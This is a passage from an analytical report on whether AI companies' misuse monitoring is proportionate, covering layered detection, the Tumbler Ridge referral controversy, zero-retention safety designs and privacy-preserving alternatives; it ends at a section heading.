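The main public evidence for monitoring comes from the companies' own threat reports, which are collections of case studies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm, including scams, surveillance and biological misuse. The June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) has ten cases, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) has eight.

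These reports are good evidence that serious misuse happens and that companies catch some of it, but weak evidence of how much they catch, because the companies choose which cases to report. In a news story carried by the radio station WDBO, Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found.

Anthropic has also analysed a larger sample of 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* reports that the company recorded 13,873 actions by these accounts, or about 17 each. This average may not be typical of attackers, because Anthropic included only accounts with enough detail for a thorough assessment, which was bound to favour those with many recorded actions. The sample is also small compared with the 1.45 million accounts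 that Anthropic banned for all reasons in the second half of 2025.

Case studies can't show how many misusers a company missed, or how many innocent accounts its staff looked through. An assessor also needs to know what started each investigation. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists detection tools, the enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources as possible starting points. If most of the cases began with a partner's tip, monitoring every user contributed less to finding misuse than the case studies suggest.

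An absence of cases is also hard to interpret. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, only one case in the September 2026 report involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos-class models, and it was a case of illicit distillation (using a model's answers to train another model without permission). The stricter safeguards on those models may be working, but it is too early to count this as a success, because Fable 5 had been available for less than three months when the reporting period ended and investigations take time.

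### Why the order of counting matters

The *marginal contribution* of a layer is the extra misuse it catches or prevents when the other layers are already running. On the example service, the classifier catches 800 of the 1,000 misusers and account-level analysis catches 500. If the two are independent, the analysis catches half of the 200 misusers the classifier missed. It therefore catches 100 more misusers a month, which raises the share caught by 10 percentage points. It also flags about 19,600 more innocent accounts, or about 196 for each extra misuser caught.

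The result is different if the assessor starts with account-level analysis and then adds the classifier:

| Layer | If counted first | If counted second |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 800 misusers, 198,100 innocent accounts | 400 misusers, 197,700 innocent accounts |
| Account-level analysis | 500 misusers, 20,000 innocent accounts | 100 misusers, 19,600 innocent accounts |

Both figures are correct, but only the 100 measures how much protection the service would lose by dropping account-level analysis and keeping the classifier. A company defending the analysis will still quote the 500, while a critic will quote the 100.

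However, the assessor can't use the second column to judge both layers at once. Its figures add up to 500 misusers, while the two layers together catch 900. Both layers catch the other 400, so each layer looks unnecessary for catching them while the other is running. If the two layers were identical, each would have a marginal contribution of zero, and an assessor who removed both for that reason would lose everything they catch. The privacy officers in the nurse's case made the opposite mistake by crediting every layer with the whole benefit. The assessor should remove one layer at a time and remeasure the rest after each removal.

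Economists have a standard way to divide credit, the *Shapley value*, which averages a layer's contribution over every order in which the layers could be added. It credits the classifier with 600 misusers and account-level analysis with 300, which add up to the correct total of 900. This is useful for dividing a safety budget but not for deciding whether to drop the analysis, because without it the service would catch 100 fewer misusers, not 300.

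Some layers add protection only when combined with another. Account-level analysis needs stored conversations, so the extra 100 catches depend on the log, even though the log catches nobody by itself. If the company deleted the log, it would also lose the analysis, and reviewers would lose the context for the classifier's flags. The assessor should count the 100 catches once, for the log and the analysis together, and weigh them against the burden of both.

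### Measuring the overlap

The figure of 100 assumes that the two layers find misusers independently. If all 500 misusers caught by account-level analysis were among the classifier's 800, the analysis would add nobody. If it specialised in misuse that shows only across many requests, it might catch all 200 misusers the classifier missed. The companies' argument about patterns implies a figure nearer to 200. A company can test this by counting the confirmed misusers flagged by each layer and by both.

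Knowing the overlap also helps with a more basic problem. A classifier's catch rate is 80% only if there really are 1,000 misusers, and no real company knows its total. Ecologists who want to know how many fish are in a lake catch some, mark them, release them and see how many turn up in a second catch. The same method gives an estimate here:

800 × 500 ÷ 400 = 1,000

This works only if the layers are independent. If they tend to find the same people, the estimate is too low. For example, if all 500 are among the 800, the formula gives a total of 800, and the assessor would wrongly conclude that the classifier had caught everyone. If the layers specialise in different misuse, the estimate is too high.

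A better check uses misusers whom the company learned about in some other way, such as from victims, the police or another company. The assessor can count how many of them the classifier had already flagged, and how many had been flagged only by account-level analysis. This sample has its own bias, because victims report scams more readily than covert propaganda, but it does not depend on what the tested layers detected.

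A company could also switch off one layer for a random group of accounts and compare the results. That might be acceptable for comment spam, but few ethics boards would approve it for planned violence.

### A hundred spammers or one gunman

Counting misusers gives a spammer the same weight as a murderer. If the 100 extra misusers on the example service are all committing advertising fraud, the service wrongly flags 196 people for each fraudster it catches. An assessor might reasonably decide that advertisers should bear the loss instead.

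Suppose one of the 100 is planning a mass shooting, and catching such a person prevents the attack half the time. Account-level analysis would then prevent one mass shooting every two months, with about 39,200 wrong flags for each one prevented. Most people would probably accept that.

One account in a hundred has completely changed the answer, and something so rare is very hard to measure. If the analysis found no one planning an attack in twelve months, that would prove little either way, because the true rate could still be as high as one such person every four months, using the usual 95% confidence limit.

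The assessor should ask the company to break down each layer's marginal contribution by type of harm. Otherwise the company can justify a layer by citing terrorism when nearly all the additional people it catches are fraudsters. The chance of catching a terrorist still counts, but the company should state how likely it thinks this is and give its evidence.

### What happened at Tumbler Ridge

The Tumbler Ridge shooting is a difficult test for any argument about adding layers, because OpenAI's monitoring detected the shooter's account and eight people still died.

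In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote that an automated system detected the account in June 2025 and human reviewers then examined it (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI said it banned the account but did not see the "credible and imminent planning" that it required before telling the police. The user then used a second account. On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who return, but the company discovered the second account only after her name became public.

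What happened inside OpenAI is in dispute. In a lawsuit filed in San Francisco on 21 September 2026, British Columbia alleges that the review team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company's leadership refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The Wall Street Journal had earlier reported that some safety staff wanted to alert the police. No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of related claims, arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia.

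The province's first claim relies on *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California ruling that psychotherapists can have a duty to protect people whom their patients threaten. Sharma (2026) points out in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that no court has applied such a duty to an AI company. The comparison is far from exact, because a therapist knows the patient and usually has some training in judging danger.

OpenAI has also contested access to the evidence. British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked the company for information about its policies and the shooter's interactions with its applications. When OpenAI did not comply, the commissioner opened an investigation in June, then issued an order in September. La Presse Canadienne's *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge* (2026) reports that OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review that order. The investigation concerns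 how ChatGPT used personal data in its answers and whether those answers might have influenced behaviour, so it may never settle whether OpenAI should have called the police.

In the California lawsuits, a federal judge ruled on 3 December that most of the chat logs must become public on 8 December. She allowed only narrow redactions, including of conversations about making weapons (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). The logs may let outsiders judge for the first time whether the reviewers made a reasonable decision given what they could see.

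Based on the known facts, collecting more data about the first account would probably have changed little. The classifier had found the account, and the reviewers had access to the conversations when they decided that the case fell below the threshold. The failures came after detection, in the referral decision and the search for returning users.

The shooter's second account is the best argument for another layer. An identity check might have kept her off the service or linked her two accounts. But OpenAI has not said whether its systems ever flagged the second account, according to the journalist Mark Follman (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*). It is also unclear what another ban would have achieved, since the first did not prevent the attack.

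### Should companies have to tell the police?

Many Canadians concluded that OpenAI should not have been free to decide. Giansante's *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* compares AI companies with banks, which must report suspicious transactions, and with health professionals, who must report dangerous patients. An AI company sets its own threshold for reporting and faces no penalty for getting it wrong. Owen and Hayes's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* uses the case to argue that Canada should regulate chatbots under a revised online harms law.

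OpenAI's change of policy supports this view to some extent. O'Leary wrote that the company has since loosened its criteria and would report the same account today. The company chose the old threshold and now thinks that choice was wrong, though it reached that view knowing the outcome.

In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, the law professor Robert Diab doubts that a legal duty to report would help. He notes that police had visited the shooter's home several times for mental health crises and had seized guns there, which the lawful owner later petitioned to get back. She had been hospitalized involuntarily more than once. OpenAI had only the text of her chats, on a service where people also write crime novels and vent their anger. Diab expects that a duty would make companies report anything ambiguous to protect themselves, leaving the police to assess the reports.

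His facts can also support the opposing argument. The police knew about the guns and the crises, OpenAI knew about the violent conversations, and the combination was more alarming than either set of facts alone. Combining records makes a monitoring stack intrusive, but it can also make a referral useful. It is unknown whether the police would have acted on the combined information, so the lawsuit's claim that one phone call "could have prevented the tragedy" is possible but unproven.

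The assessor can work out the marginal contribution of a lower reporting threshold as if it were an added layer. Suppose reviewers on the example service see 1,000 violent conversations a month, two of them from people planning attacks. Under a strict threshold, the company refers 20 users to the police, including one of the planners. Under a looser threshold, it refers 300, including both. The looser threshold leads to the referral of one more planner and 279 more innocent people. Because it requires no new data, a review of data collection alone would record no extra burden, even though a visit from armed officers is a much heavier burden than a classifier's score.

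One compromise is to send reports to an independent body of trained threat assessors, which would decide what to pass on to the police. Canada already has a similar body for suspicious bank transactions. Diab accepts that this could reduce over-reporting, but objects that companies would still have to scan everyone's chats to find the cases. This is a good objection to introducing such scanning, but it is weaker if the company already scans every conversation for other reasons.

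Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, would first require companies to publish their standards for escalating a case and how many disclosures they make to the authorities each year. If the standards then looked too strict, the government could develop uniform ones. This order seems right, since outsiders can't tell whether a company's threshold is too high without knowing what it is and how often cases meet it. So far, the Tumbler Ridge case supports examining the referral decision much more than it supports collecting more data from every user.

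Canada's Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026, is close to Geist's proposal. It would require chatbot operators to describe any protocol they have for alerting the police to serious risks and to disclose how often they use it, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34* (2026). GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms* adds that a new commission could issue guidance on when to contact the police.

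Critics think the effect would be broader. In an opinion article for the Epoch Times, Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms argues that vague duties and fines of up to 3% of global revenue would lead companies to monitor and report more. He points to a clause requiring chatbots to interrupt conversations in which users express an intention to kill or seriously injure someone. His organisation is campaigning against the bill, but he is right that a company can't find those conversations without scanning the others. The bill was still in committee in early December, with amendments due in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

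### Misusers who go elsewhere

Catching a misuser prevents less harm if they continue on a rival service or with a downloaded model that no company monitors. An assessor should subtract this *displacement* from each layer's contribution.

Let *d* be the share of caught misusers who move elsewhere, and *q* the share of the original harm that they can still do there. A layer that catches *n* misusers then prevents as much harm as if it had stopped this many of them completely:

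n × (1 − dq)

If half of the 100 extra misusers move elsewhere and can still do 80% of the harm, the layer prevents only as much harm as fully stopping 60 misusers would. That raises the number of wrong flags per misuser stopped from 196 to about 327.

There seems to be no good published estimate of either number. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and that some operators use different AI models at different stages of their work. This makes displacement plausible, but an operator who used several models all along has not necessarily moved because of a ban.

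Both numbers surely depend on the misuse. A professional romance scammer has a strong reason to switch to another model, and a modest one can write love letters, so monitoring him may do little more than delay him. A complex cyberattack may require a better model than any the attacker can download, which makes monitoring the most capable models more worthwhile. A teenager who talks to a chatbot about violence during a crisis may never think of installing another one. If she did, no reviewer would see the conversation or be able to refer it to the police.

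A company can learn something about displacement from influence operations because their output is public. If a fake news site keeps posting at the same rate after the company bans its accounts, the ban prevented little. A drop in output lasting several months gives the company at least a rough measure of what the ban achieved. Scams and planned violence leave less public evidence, so the assessor will usually have to try several values of *d* and *q* and check whether the layer is still justified under the pessimistic ones.

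## Searching for a less intrusive combination

The third question of the proportionality test is whether milder means would work as well. An assessor who considers one layer at a time will nearly always answer no, because the other layers stay as they are and any cut reduces protection to some degree. Reviewing the whole stack means comparing combinations of layers. Four layers that can each be on or off make 16 combinations. Account-level analysis requires stored conversations, so only 12 are possible, and each of those has many versions with different thresholds and retention periods.

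The less intrusive combination may include a stronger layer. Suppose the example service buys a classifier that still wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent conversations but catches 90% of misusers instead of 80%. The new classifier alone catches 900 misusers a month, as many as the old classifier and account-level analysis caught together. The company could then drop the account-level analysis, stop keeping logs for it, and flag about 19,700 fewer innocent accounts. None of the four privacy officers would have proposed this, because the officer in charge of logging has no say over the classifier.

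However, the two groups of 900 may not be the same people. If the analysis previously caught 100 extortionists whose requests looked harmless individually, and the new classifier instead catches 100 more spammers, the service is now less safe. The assessor has to compare combinations by type of harm and type of privacy burden. For example, a combination that shortens the logs but sends more passports to a contractor isn't clearly less intrusive.

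### The 30-day rule

Companies rarely do this search in public, but in 2026 customers forced two of them to. Until June, businesses with a zero data retention contract could use Anthropic's models without Anthropic storing their prompts or answers. On 9 June, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of storage for its new Mythos-class models, including Fable 5, so that it could look for misuse across many requests. Consumers noticed no change because Anthropic already stored their chats.

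The rule came with safeguards. By default, no employee could open a stored conversation. A small group of approved reviewers could do so through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag. Anthropic recorded every access in a log that reviewers could not alter. On Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, the data stayed with the cloud provider.

Many businesses still objected. Microsoft restricted its internal use of the models, according to Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026). *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning benchmark, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because it would have had to expose its private questions. In an August risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*,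 Anthropic called the rule essential but predicted that it would be unpopular and could hurt the business, "especially if competitors do not follow".

OpenAI did not follow Anthropic, and on 19 August it previewed *Private Safety Processing*, a system for finding patterns across requests without giving its staff access to the content. The Wall Street Journal saw this as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. In early September, twelve weeks after its rule took effect, Anthropic announced *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, which lets businesses keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts.

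### Who holds the data and who sees the alert

In both new designs, the AI company's software detects misuse, while the customer can keep the conversations. The designs differ in how much they store and who learns of a problem.

Under Private Safety Processing, a classifier first checks each exchange separately. If the classifier refers the exchange for further analysis, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to the customer's storage for 30 days. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, which summarises OpenAI's implementation guide, adds that OpenAI keeps an index but no copy. Automated systems can then examine related exchanges together. If they find a risk, OpenAI receives only the category and severity of the alert and decides whether to act. The customer gets the full alert and can share the content to appeal, according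 to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards analyses a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyber or biological weapons or the use of stolen credentials. It sends any flags to the customer, whose own staff investigate. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as three separate options, so a business may have only one or two of them.

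| | Anthropic's June rule | Private Safety Processing with zero data retention | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with all options on |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system stores for 30 days | All prompts and answers | Referred or sampled exchanges | Activity data from a rolling window |
| Where | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | In the customer's cloud storage | In the customer's cloud storage |
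| Who holds the keys | Anthropic by default; eligible customers can add their own | The customer can add its own, and OpenAI's key alone then can't decrypt the data | The customer |
| What signal leaves | A flag to the company's reviewers | Category and severity to OpenAI, full alert to the customer | A flag to the customer |
| Who can review the content | Approved reviewers at Anthropic, or at AWS on its Bedrock platform | The customer's staff | The customer's staff |

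Storing only some exchanges greatly reduces how much a service holds. If the example service stored the roughly 0.1% of conversations that its classifier flags and a random 1% of the rest, it would hold about 2.2 million conversations instead of 200 million. But detecting a pattern takes at least two conversations, and if a misuser has 30 that the classifier doesn't flag, the random sample has only about a 4% chance of including two or more. The design therefore depends on classifiers referring even faintly suspicious exchanges, and the assessor should ask what share of traffic they refer.

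A customer who holds the encryption key can cut off Anthropic's access to stored data, but until then Anthropic's systems can still read it. Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* explains that the key stays in the customer's cloud and that Anthropic uses it to encrypt the data. The customer can audit each use of the key and can disable it, after which Anthropic loses the ability to decrypt the data within about an hour. This is valuable after a breach or a dispute.

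### The roll-outs by December

OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing in phases on 22 September, according to Convective. OpenAI had promised a technical white paper that month, and its developer documentation now refers customers to an appendix of that paper.

The documentation also describes two fallbacks. After written notice, OpenAI can stop offering a customer zero data retention on a particular model and keep that customer's content on its own servers, encrypted and closed to human review unless the law requires such review. It can instead keep flagged conversations and let staff read them if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Even under zero data retention, OpenAI also keeps images for manual review if a classifier marks them as possible child sexual abuse material.

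Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is less far along. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists it as available to eligible organisations, but the company's help page still describes a phased introduction. In the meantime, Anthropic lets eligible customers use the Fable models with ordinary zero data retention for their own internal business applications. On Bedrock, this concession ends on 31 December 2026. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, 30-day storage will then apply to all traffic, and customer-owned storage is currently only planned.

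A clause in Anthropic's documentation allows the company to keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years, even under zero data retention. This is hard to reconcile with the promise that customers keep their own data. An assessor should ask whether the clause applies to businesses that use Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and, if it does, who at Anthropic can open the retained copy.

### Was the storage necessary?

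Anthropic originally claimed that somebody must keep the conversations for a month, and that this must be Anthropic or a cloud provider acting for it. The company has largely given up the second claim for large businesses, but it still defends the first, since its new design also uses a 30-day window.

The temporary concession raises doubts about the first part too. Since September, some customers have used Anthropic's most capable generally available models with no stored window. Anthropic could reply that these are known companies with contracts, that real-time classifiers still check their traffic, and that it can withdraw the concession if someone misuses it. This is sensible, but it supports stricter storage for riskier customers rather than one rule for everybody. Known customers also carry some risk, since Anthropic itself cites thefts of business credentials as a reason for monitoring.

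The two announcements don't show that the June rule was never needed. A company that is losing customers may accept weaker protection to win them back, and neither company said in its announcement how many misusers the new design catches compared with the old one. A rival's milder design still gives an assessor good reason to demand a test of whether it works as well.

It is more troubling that this search has served organisations rather than consumers. Anthropic says it talked with a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every American bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. These customers could refuse to buy the product, and within three months they had a promise of something better. Consumers had lived with stored chats for years. Axios reports that Private Safety Processing doesn't cover ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus or Pro plans, and Anthropic designed its safeguards for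 organisations. If a company looks for milder means only when large customers threaten to leave, the lack of a milder design for everyone else is poor evidence that one is impossible.

The business designs are technically difficult to copy for consumers, though, because the customer may be the person misusing the account. A provider can alert a hospital when an employee misuses its account, but a scammer with a personal subscription is his own customer. An alert would let him know he had been noticed, and if he held the only key, he could disable it and make the evidence unreadable. OpenAI's version is easier to adapt, because the company receives a category and severity and can act without the content. For consumers, OpenAI would have to store the encrypted chats itself and make sure a suspect couldn't destroy them during an investigation, which would give consumers weaker control than businesses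 have.

### Claims that outsiders cannot check

Even if an AI company promises that no employee sees the content of conversations, software written by someone at the company still has to decrypt them to compare them, wherever they are stored. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* made this point in early September, when neither company had published its detailed criteria for flagging a conversation or an independent audit of its design. The article also asked whether a court could reach logs on a customer's servers in a lawsuit against the AI company. The customer may now receive the subpoenas itself.

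In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia considers OpenAI's architecture entirely feasible, since security teams have worked with derived signals for a generation, but thinks verification is the hard part. He also says that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information. The assessor should find out what the system retains, because an index of suspicious accounts can be revealing even without the text.

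Two techniques could remove some of the doubt by letting customers test part of what OpenAI promises. With *confidential computing*, a server processes data in a protected part of its hardware that the server's operator can't read. With *remote attestation*, the hardware produces a signed fingerprint of the program it is running, and the customer checks this against the fingerprint of a version that someone has inspected. If OpenAI ran different software, the fingerprints wouldn't match.

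A fingerprint identifies the program but doesn't show whether the program is fair or sends out too much information, so an expert still has to read the code. Each update changes the fingerprint and requires another inspection, and companies update misuse detection often because attackers adapt. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds such systems, lists software updates, appeals and trust boundaries among their challenges. Appeals are awkward because the reviewer can't see what the system flagged, so a customer who has done nothing wrong may have to hand over the conversations that the design was protecting.

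### When the employer does the watching

Suppose the nurse uses the chatbot through her hospital. Under the June rule, a flag on her questions about lethal doses might have led a stranger at Anthropic to read them. Under the new safeguards, someone at the hospital would read them instead, because the customer now staffs the alert queue, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

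Review by hospital staff has advantages for the nurse. They know that nurses handle dangerous drugs, so they should dismiss the flag faster than an outsider would. They may also be trained and authorised to see patient information, which was a common demand among Anthropic's customers. But her manager, unlike a stranger in San Francisco, has influence over her shifts and her next promotion. If she once used a work computer to ask about her divorce, she would probably rather the stranger read it.

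The burden on the nurse may have grown, even though Anthropic holds less data and its employees read less. An assessor who looks only at Anthropic would record a large improvement. The assessor should also count the hospital that employs her as a recipient and ask for limits on what it can do with the data. For example, reviewers could sit outside her line of management and see only flagged exchanges. The contract could also forbid the hospital from using flags for anything except the listed kinds of serious misuse.

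Customers also differ in how well they can review flags. A large bank has a security department, but in a firm of six people, the flagged user may be the person who receives the alerts. If a customer does nothing, OpenAI can still act on the flag's category and severity. Anthropic's announcement doesn't describe what the company itself learns from a flag, so the assessor should ask what happens when a customer ignores one.

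### Looking at groups instead of accounts

Companies have other ways to make a stack of monitoring measures less intrusive, and some would work for consumers. One is to study usage in aggregate. Anthropic introduced a tool for this, Clio, in December 2024. A model identifies the topic of each conversation, and software groups similar conversations. A model then writes a title and description for each group, leaving out private details. The system discards groups that are too small and shows analysts the rest instead of the individual conversations.

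Clio can reveal misuse that nobody was looking for. Anthropic reported that Clio had exposed a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search results, although no individual conversation necessarily broke the rules. This makes it a good replacement for having staff browse logs to learn what new misuse looks like.

Aggregate analysis can't replace account-level analysis, because the minimum group size that protects users also hides rare misuse. If the 1,000 misusers on the example service ran 100 different schemes with ten accounts each, a minimum of 50 accounts per group could hide all of them. Once analysts find a group engaged in misuse, the company still has to trace it back to particular accounts before it can ban anyone. An assessor should ask who can do that and for which harms, because aggregation does little to protect users if staff can identify their accounts out of curiosity.

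### Proving one fact without a name

An identity check usually collects far more information than the service needs. To keep children out of adult features, a service needs to know only that a user is over 18, but a passport scan also reveals their name, face and date of birth.

A *privacy-preserving credential* separates these facts. A trusted issuer, such as a government office, checks the nurse's passport once and puts a digitally signed credential on her phone. When a service needs to check her age, the phone produces a mathematical proof that she holds a valid credential and that the date of birth on it makes her an adult. The service can check the proof without learning her name or date of birth. In a well-designed system, the issuer doesn't learn which service she used either.

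The same technique can keep out people the company has banned. The phone combines a secret in the credential with the name of the service to produce a code. A credential always produces the same code on that service and a different one elsewhere, so the company can block the code without knowing whose it is. In the Tumbler Ridge case, such a code might have linked the shooter's two accounts without giving OpenAI her name.

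But the police can't identify a person from a code alone. If referral to the police is one of the reasons for checking identities, the credential is less useful for this than a passport. The issuer could keep a way of revealing the name under a court order, but then the link between name and chats would exist again, and someone might steal or misuse it.

A working credential also makes wrongful bans harder to escape. Today, a wrongly banned user can open another account, which is a crude remedy but sometimes the only one. Under the credential system, she would be shut out until the company accepted her appeal. People without suitable documents or phones would need another way to get access, and a determined misuser could borrow or buy somebody else's credential. The credential removes the certain link between a user's name and the log, but her chats may still reveal who she is.

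### Keeping less, or keeping it for less time

A shorter retention period is the most obvious change. If the example service's safety systems could use only the last seven days of conversations instead of the last 30, they would have access to about 47 million conversations at a time instead of 200 million. Users could still open their older chats, but the safety systems and staff could not.

What the company loses depends on how fast misusers work. In *best-of-N jailbreaking*, someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will succeed. An attacker who does this in an afternoon is as visible in a seven-day log as in a 30-day one. A patient attacker is not. Thirty slightly suspicious requests that each multiply the odds by 1.5 bring the chance of misuse to about 95%, but if a misuser sends one a day, a seven-day log never holds more than seven of them:

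1.5⁷ ÷ 9,999 ≈ 17.1 ÷ 9,999 ≈ 1/585

No reviewer would act on odds like that. So the argument for a month of storage depends on slow campaigns such as espionage, and the company should show that it catches some of them between the eighth and thirtieth days.

A company can also store a running score for each account instead of keeping conversations longer. It multiplies the account's odds by 1.5 after each such request, saves the result and deletes the conversation on schedule. After 30 days, the odds reach the same 19 to 1. Engineers have to decide in advance what counts as suspicious, because they can't search deleted chats for a kind of misuse they discover later. Deletion also removes most of the evidence behind the score. A reviewer would find only a high score and the last seven requests, and the user couldn't show that the other 23 were innocent. The score should therefore lead to closer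 monitoring for a limited time, not directly to a ban.

*Tiered retention* is a compromise in which the company deletes most text quickly and keeps faintly suspicious text longer. If 5% of conversations on the example service fell into the longer tier, the company would keep about 10 million for the full 30 days, plus everything from the last week. Conversations with the nurse and other specialists would make up a large share of the longer tier because their work resembles misuse. Advertising fraud might never enter it, since a single click on a website doesn't look suspicious.

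### Checks only for risky capabilities

The company could also apply the heavier layers only where the service is most dangerous. Anthropic's rule already partly works this way, because businesses can still use its less capable models with zero data retention. OpenAI's identity checks for security researchers follow the same idea within one service, since someone who never asks for help with exploits doesn't need the extra access.

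Tying the checks to a whole model is simple, but the exception tends to cover more models over time. Anthropic listed two models under the 30-day rule in June and six by November, including Fable 5.2, which is generally available. As ordinary users move to newer models, a rule meant for exceptional capabilities ends up applying to everyone.

Tying the checks to particular requests is harder to engineer but spares more people. If 1% of the example service's users wanted help with exploits or advanced biology, 100,000 of its 10 million users would face an identity check. This does little to stop romance scams or fake think tanks, which any decent model can help with. It also puts nearly the whole burden on specialists, so a company that chooses it should, where possible, use a credential that proves someone's profession without revealing their name.

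### A sealed mode for consumers

Christakis proposes the most direct answer to the gap between businesses and consumers, a clearly labelled *Sealed Mode* for chatbot conversations about subjects such as health. The company would not train on these chats or use them for adverts, and would keep any personalisation separate from the rest of the account. It would also delete the chats on a strict schedule and keep human review to a minimum. Encryption would enforce as much of this as possible, so that users wouldn't have to rely on the company's promise.

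He doesn't prescribe a particular design and acknowledges that his recommendations need testing. The proposal's large advantage over general warnings not to share secrets with a chatbot is that people can still ask their questions. If monitoring deters some health questions, as the Swiss evidence suggests it might, a sealed option could lead people to ask a few of them after all.

Misusers can choose Sealed Mode too, and this is its main difficulty. A man who wants to poison his wife would label his questions as health, and so would a nurse asking similar questions. A company would probably have to keep real-time classifiers running in Sealed Mode and allow some human review for threats to life. These exceptions weaken the mode's privacy protection, and the label should state them plainly. The account's history also shouldn't show the mode, because a list of when somebody switched to "Health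 & Wellbeing" would reveal something about them.

### Testing a candidate

These changes affect one another, so the assessor should assemble a complete alternative before judging it. If the example service replaced passport scans with credentials, a leak of its conversation log would do less harm, and a given retention period would be easier to defend.

Suppose the candidate combination keeps the classifier, limits the safety systems to seven days of text, carries a suspicion score for 30 days, and requires a credential only from the 100,000 people who want risky capabilities. The company would no longer hold 10 million verified names, and its safety systems would have access to 153 million fewer conversations. The company can test the protection by replaying past cases, giving the new system only the data it would have had on each day. The replay can't find misusers whom the old system missed,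 but it exposes no new data if the company uses only cases it has already confirmed and may lawfully keep.

If the candidate catches all 900 misusers, across the same types of harm, the company has no good reason to keep the more intrusive stack. If it catches 880, it is strictly less effective, and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected the "quick freeze" of phone records for that kind of reason. The existing stack would then pass the third question, and the assessor would have to decide at the fourth whether catching 20 more misusers a month justifies the passports and the longer logs.

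## Turning the findings into one judgement

The example service's existing stack catches 20 more misusers a month than the candidate. The findings have no common unit, so the assessor will find it hard to decide whether that justifies the passports and the longer log. The assessor has counts of misusers caught and people wrongly flagged, a rough range for the number of questions that went unasked, and a description of the nurse's file.

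One way to combine the findings is to convert each one into points. Researchers in Freiburg have been developing a points system for state surveillance since about 2021, and their work shows when points are helpful or misleading.

### How the Surveillance Barometer works

The *Surveillance Barometer* is a project of the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law in Freiburg. It is the most developed version of the surveillance overall account, which German lawyers had discussed mostly as legal theory. Its researchers wanted to measure how much surveillance people are actually under, which depends on both what the law allows and how often the authorities use their powers.

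They also wanted a more consistent way to grade intrusions. In the 2010 case, the majority of the judges called the storage of phone records particularly serious, while one dissenter thought the intrusion was minor. Kilchling and Ellebrecht (2026), in *How to Design a Surveillance Barometer Model*, argue that such labels rest on intuition. They describe a method with six steps:

1. Divide private life into five areas in which people generate sensitive data, such as the home, communication and finances.
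2. List every legal provision that lets an authority collect data in those areas.
3. Grade the severity of each provision.
4. Count how often the authorities use it, and convert the count into a score from 1 to 10.
5. Multiply severity by frequency, which gives a result between 1 and 100.
6. Combine the results into indices for the whole country, a region, a type of authority or a technique.

For the third step, the researchers took 18 criteria from the case law of the Federal Constitutional Court. Nine of them measure how severe a power is. The sensitivity of the information counts most and makes up about a third of the result, while covertness and duration make up about a tenth each. The other nine measure safeguards, such as how strong a suspicion the police need, who has to approve the measure and whether the person finds out afterwards. If S is the severity and M is the strength of the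 safeguards, both on a scale up to 10, the final grade is:

S − S × 0.15 × M ÷ 10

A power with a severity of 6 gets a final grade of 5.28 if its safeguards score 8, and 5.82 if they score 2. Safeguards can lower the grade by at most 15%. Without this cap, a secret search of someone's computer, which has many legal safeguards, might get the same grade as a routine query about a phone customer's details, which has few.

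The cap is sensible, but an assessor of a chatbot shouldn't copy the weights, because they give far too little credit for deleting logs of private conversations. The duty to delete data after use makes up only 7.5% of the safeguards score, so even perfect deletion lowers the final grade by about 1%.

The researchers measured frequency on a logarithmic scale, on which an increase from 10 uses to 20 counts as much as one from 100,000 to 200,000. They chose this scale because German authorities search computers remotely only a handful of times a year but make hundreds of thousands or even millions of queries about bank accounts and phone customers.

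### What the first count found

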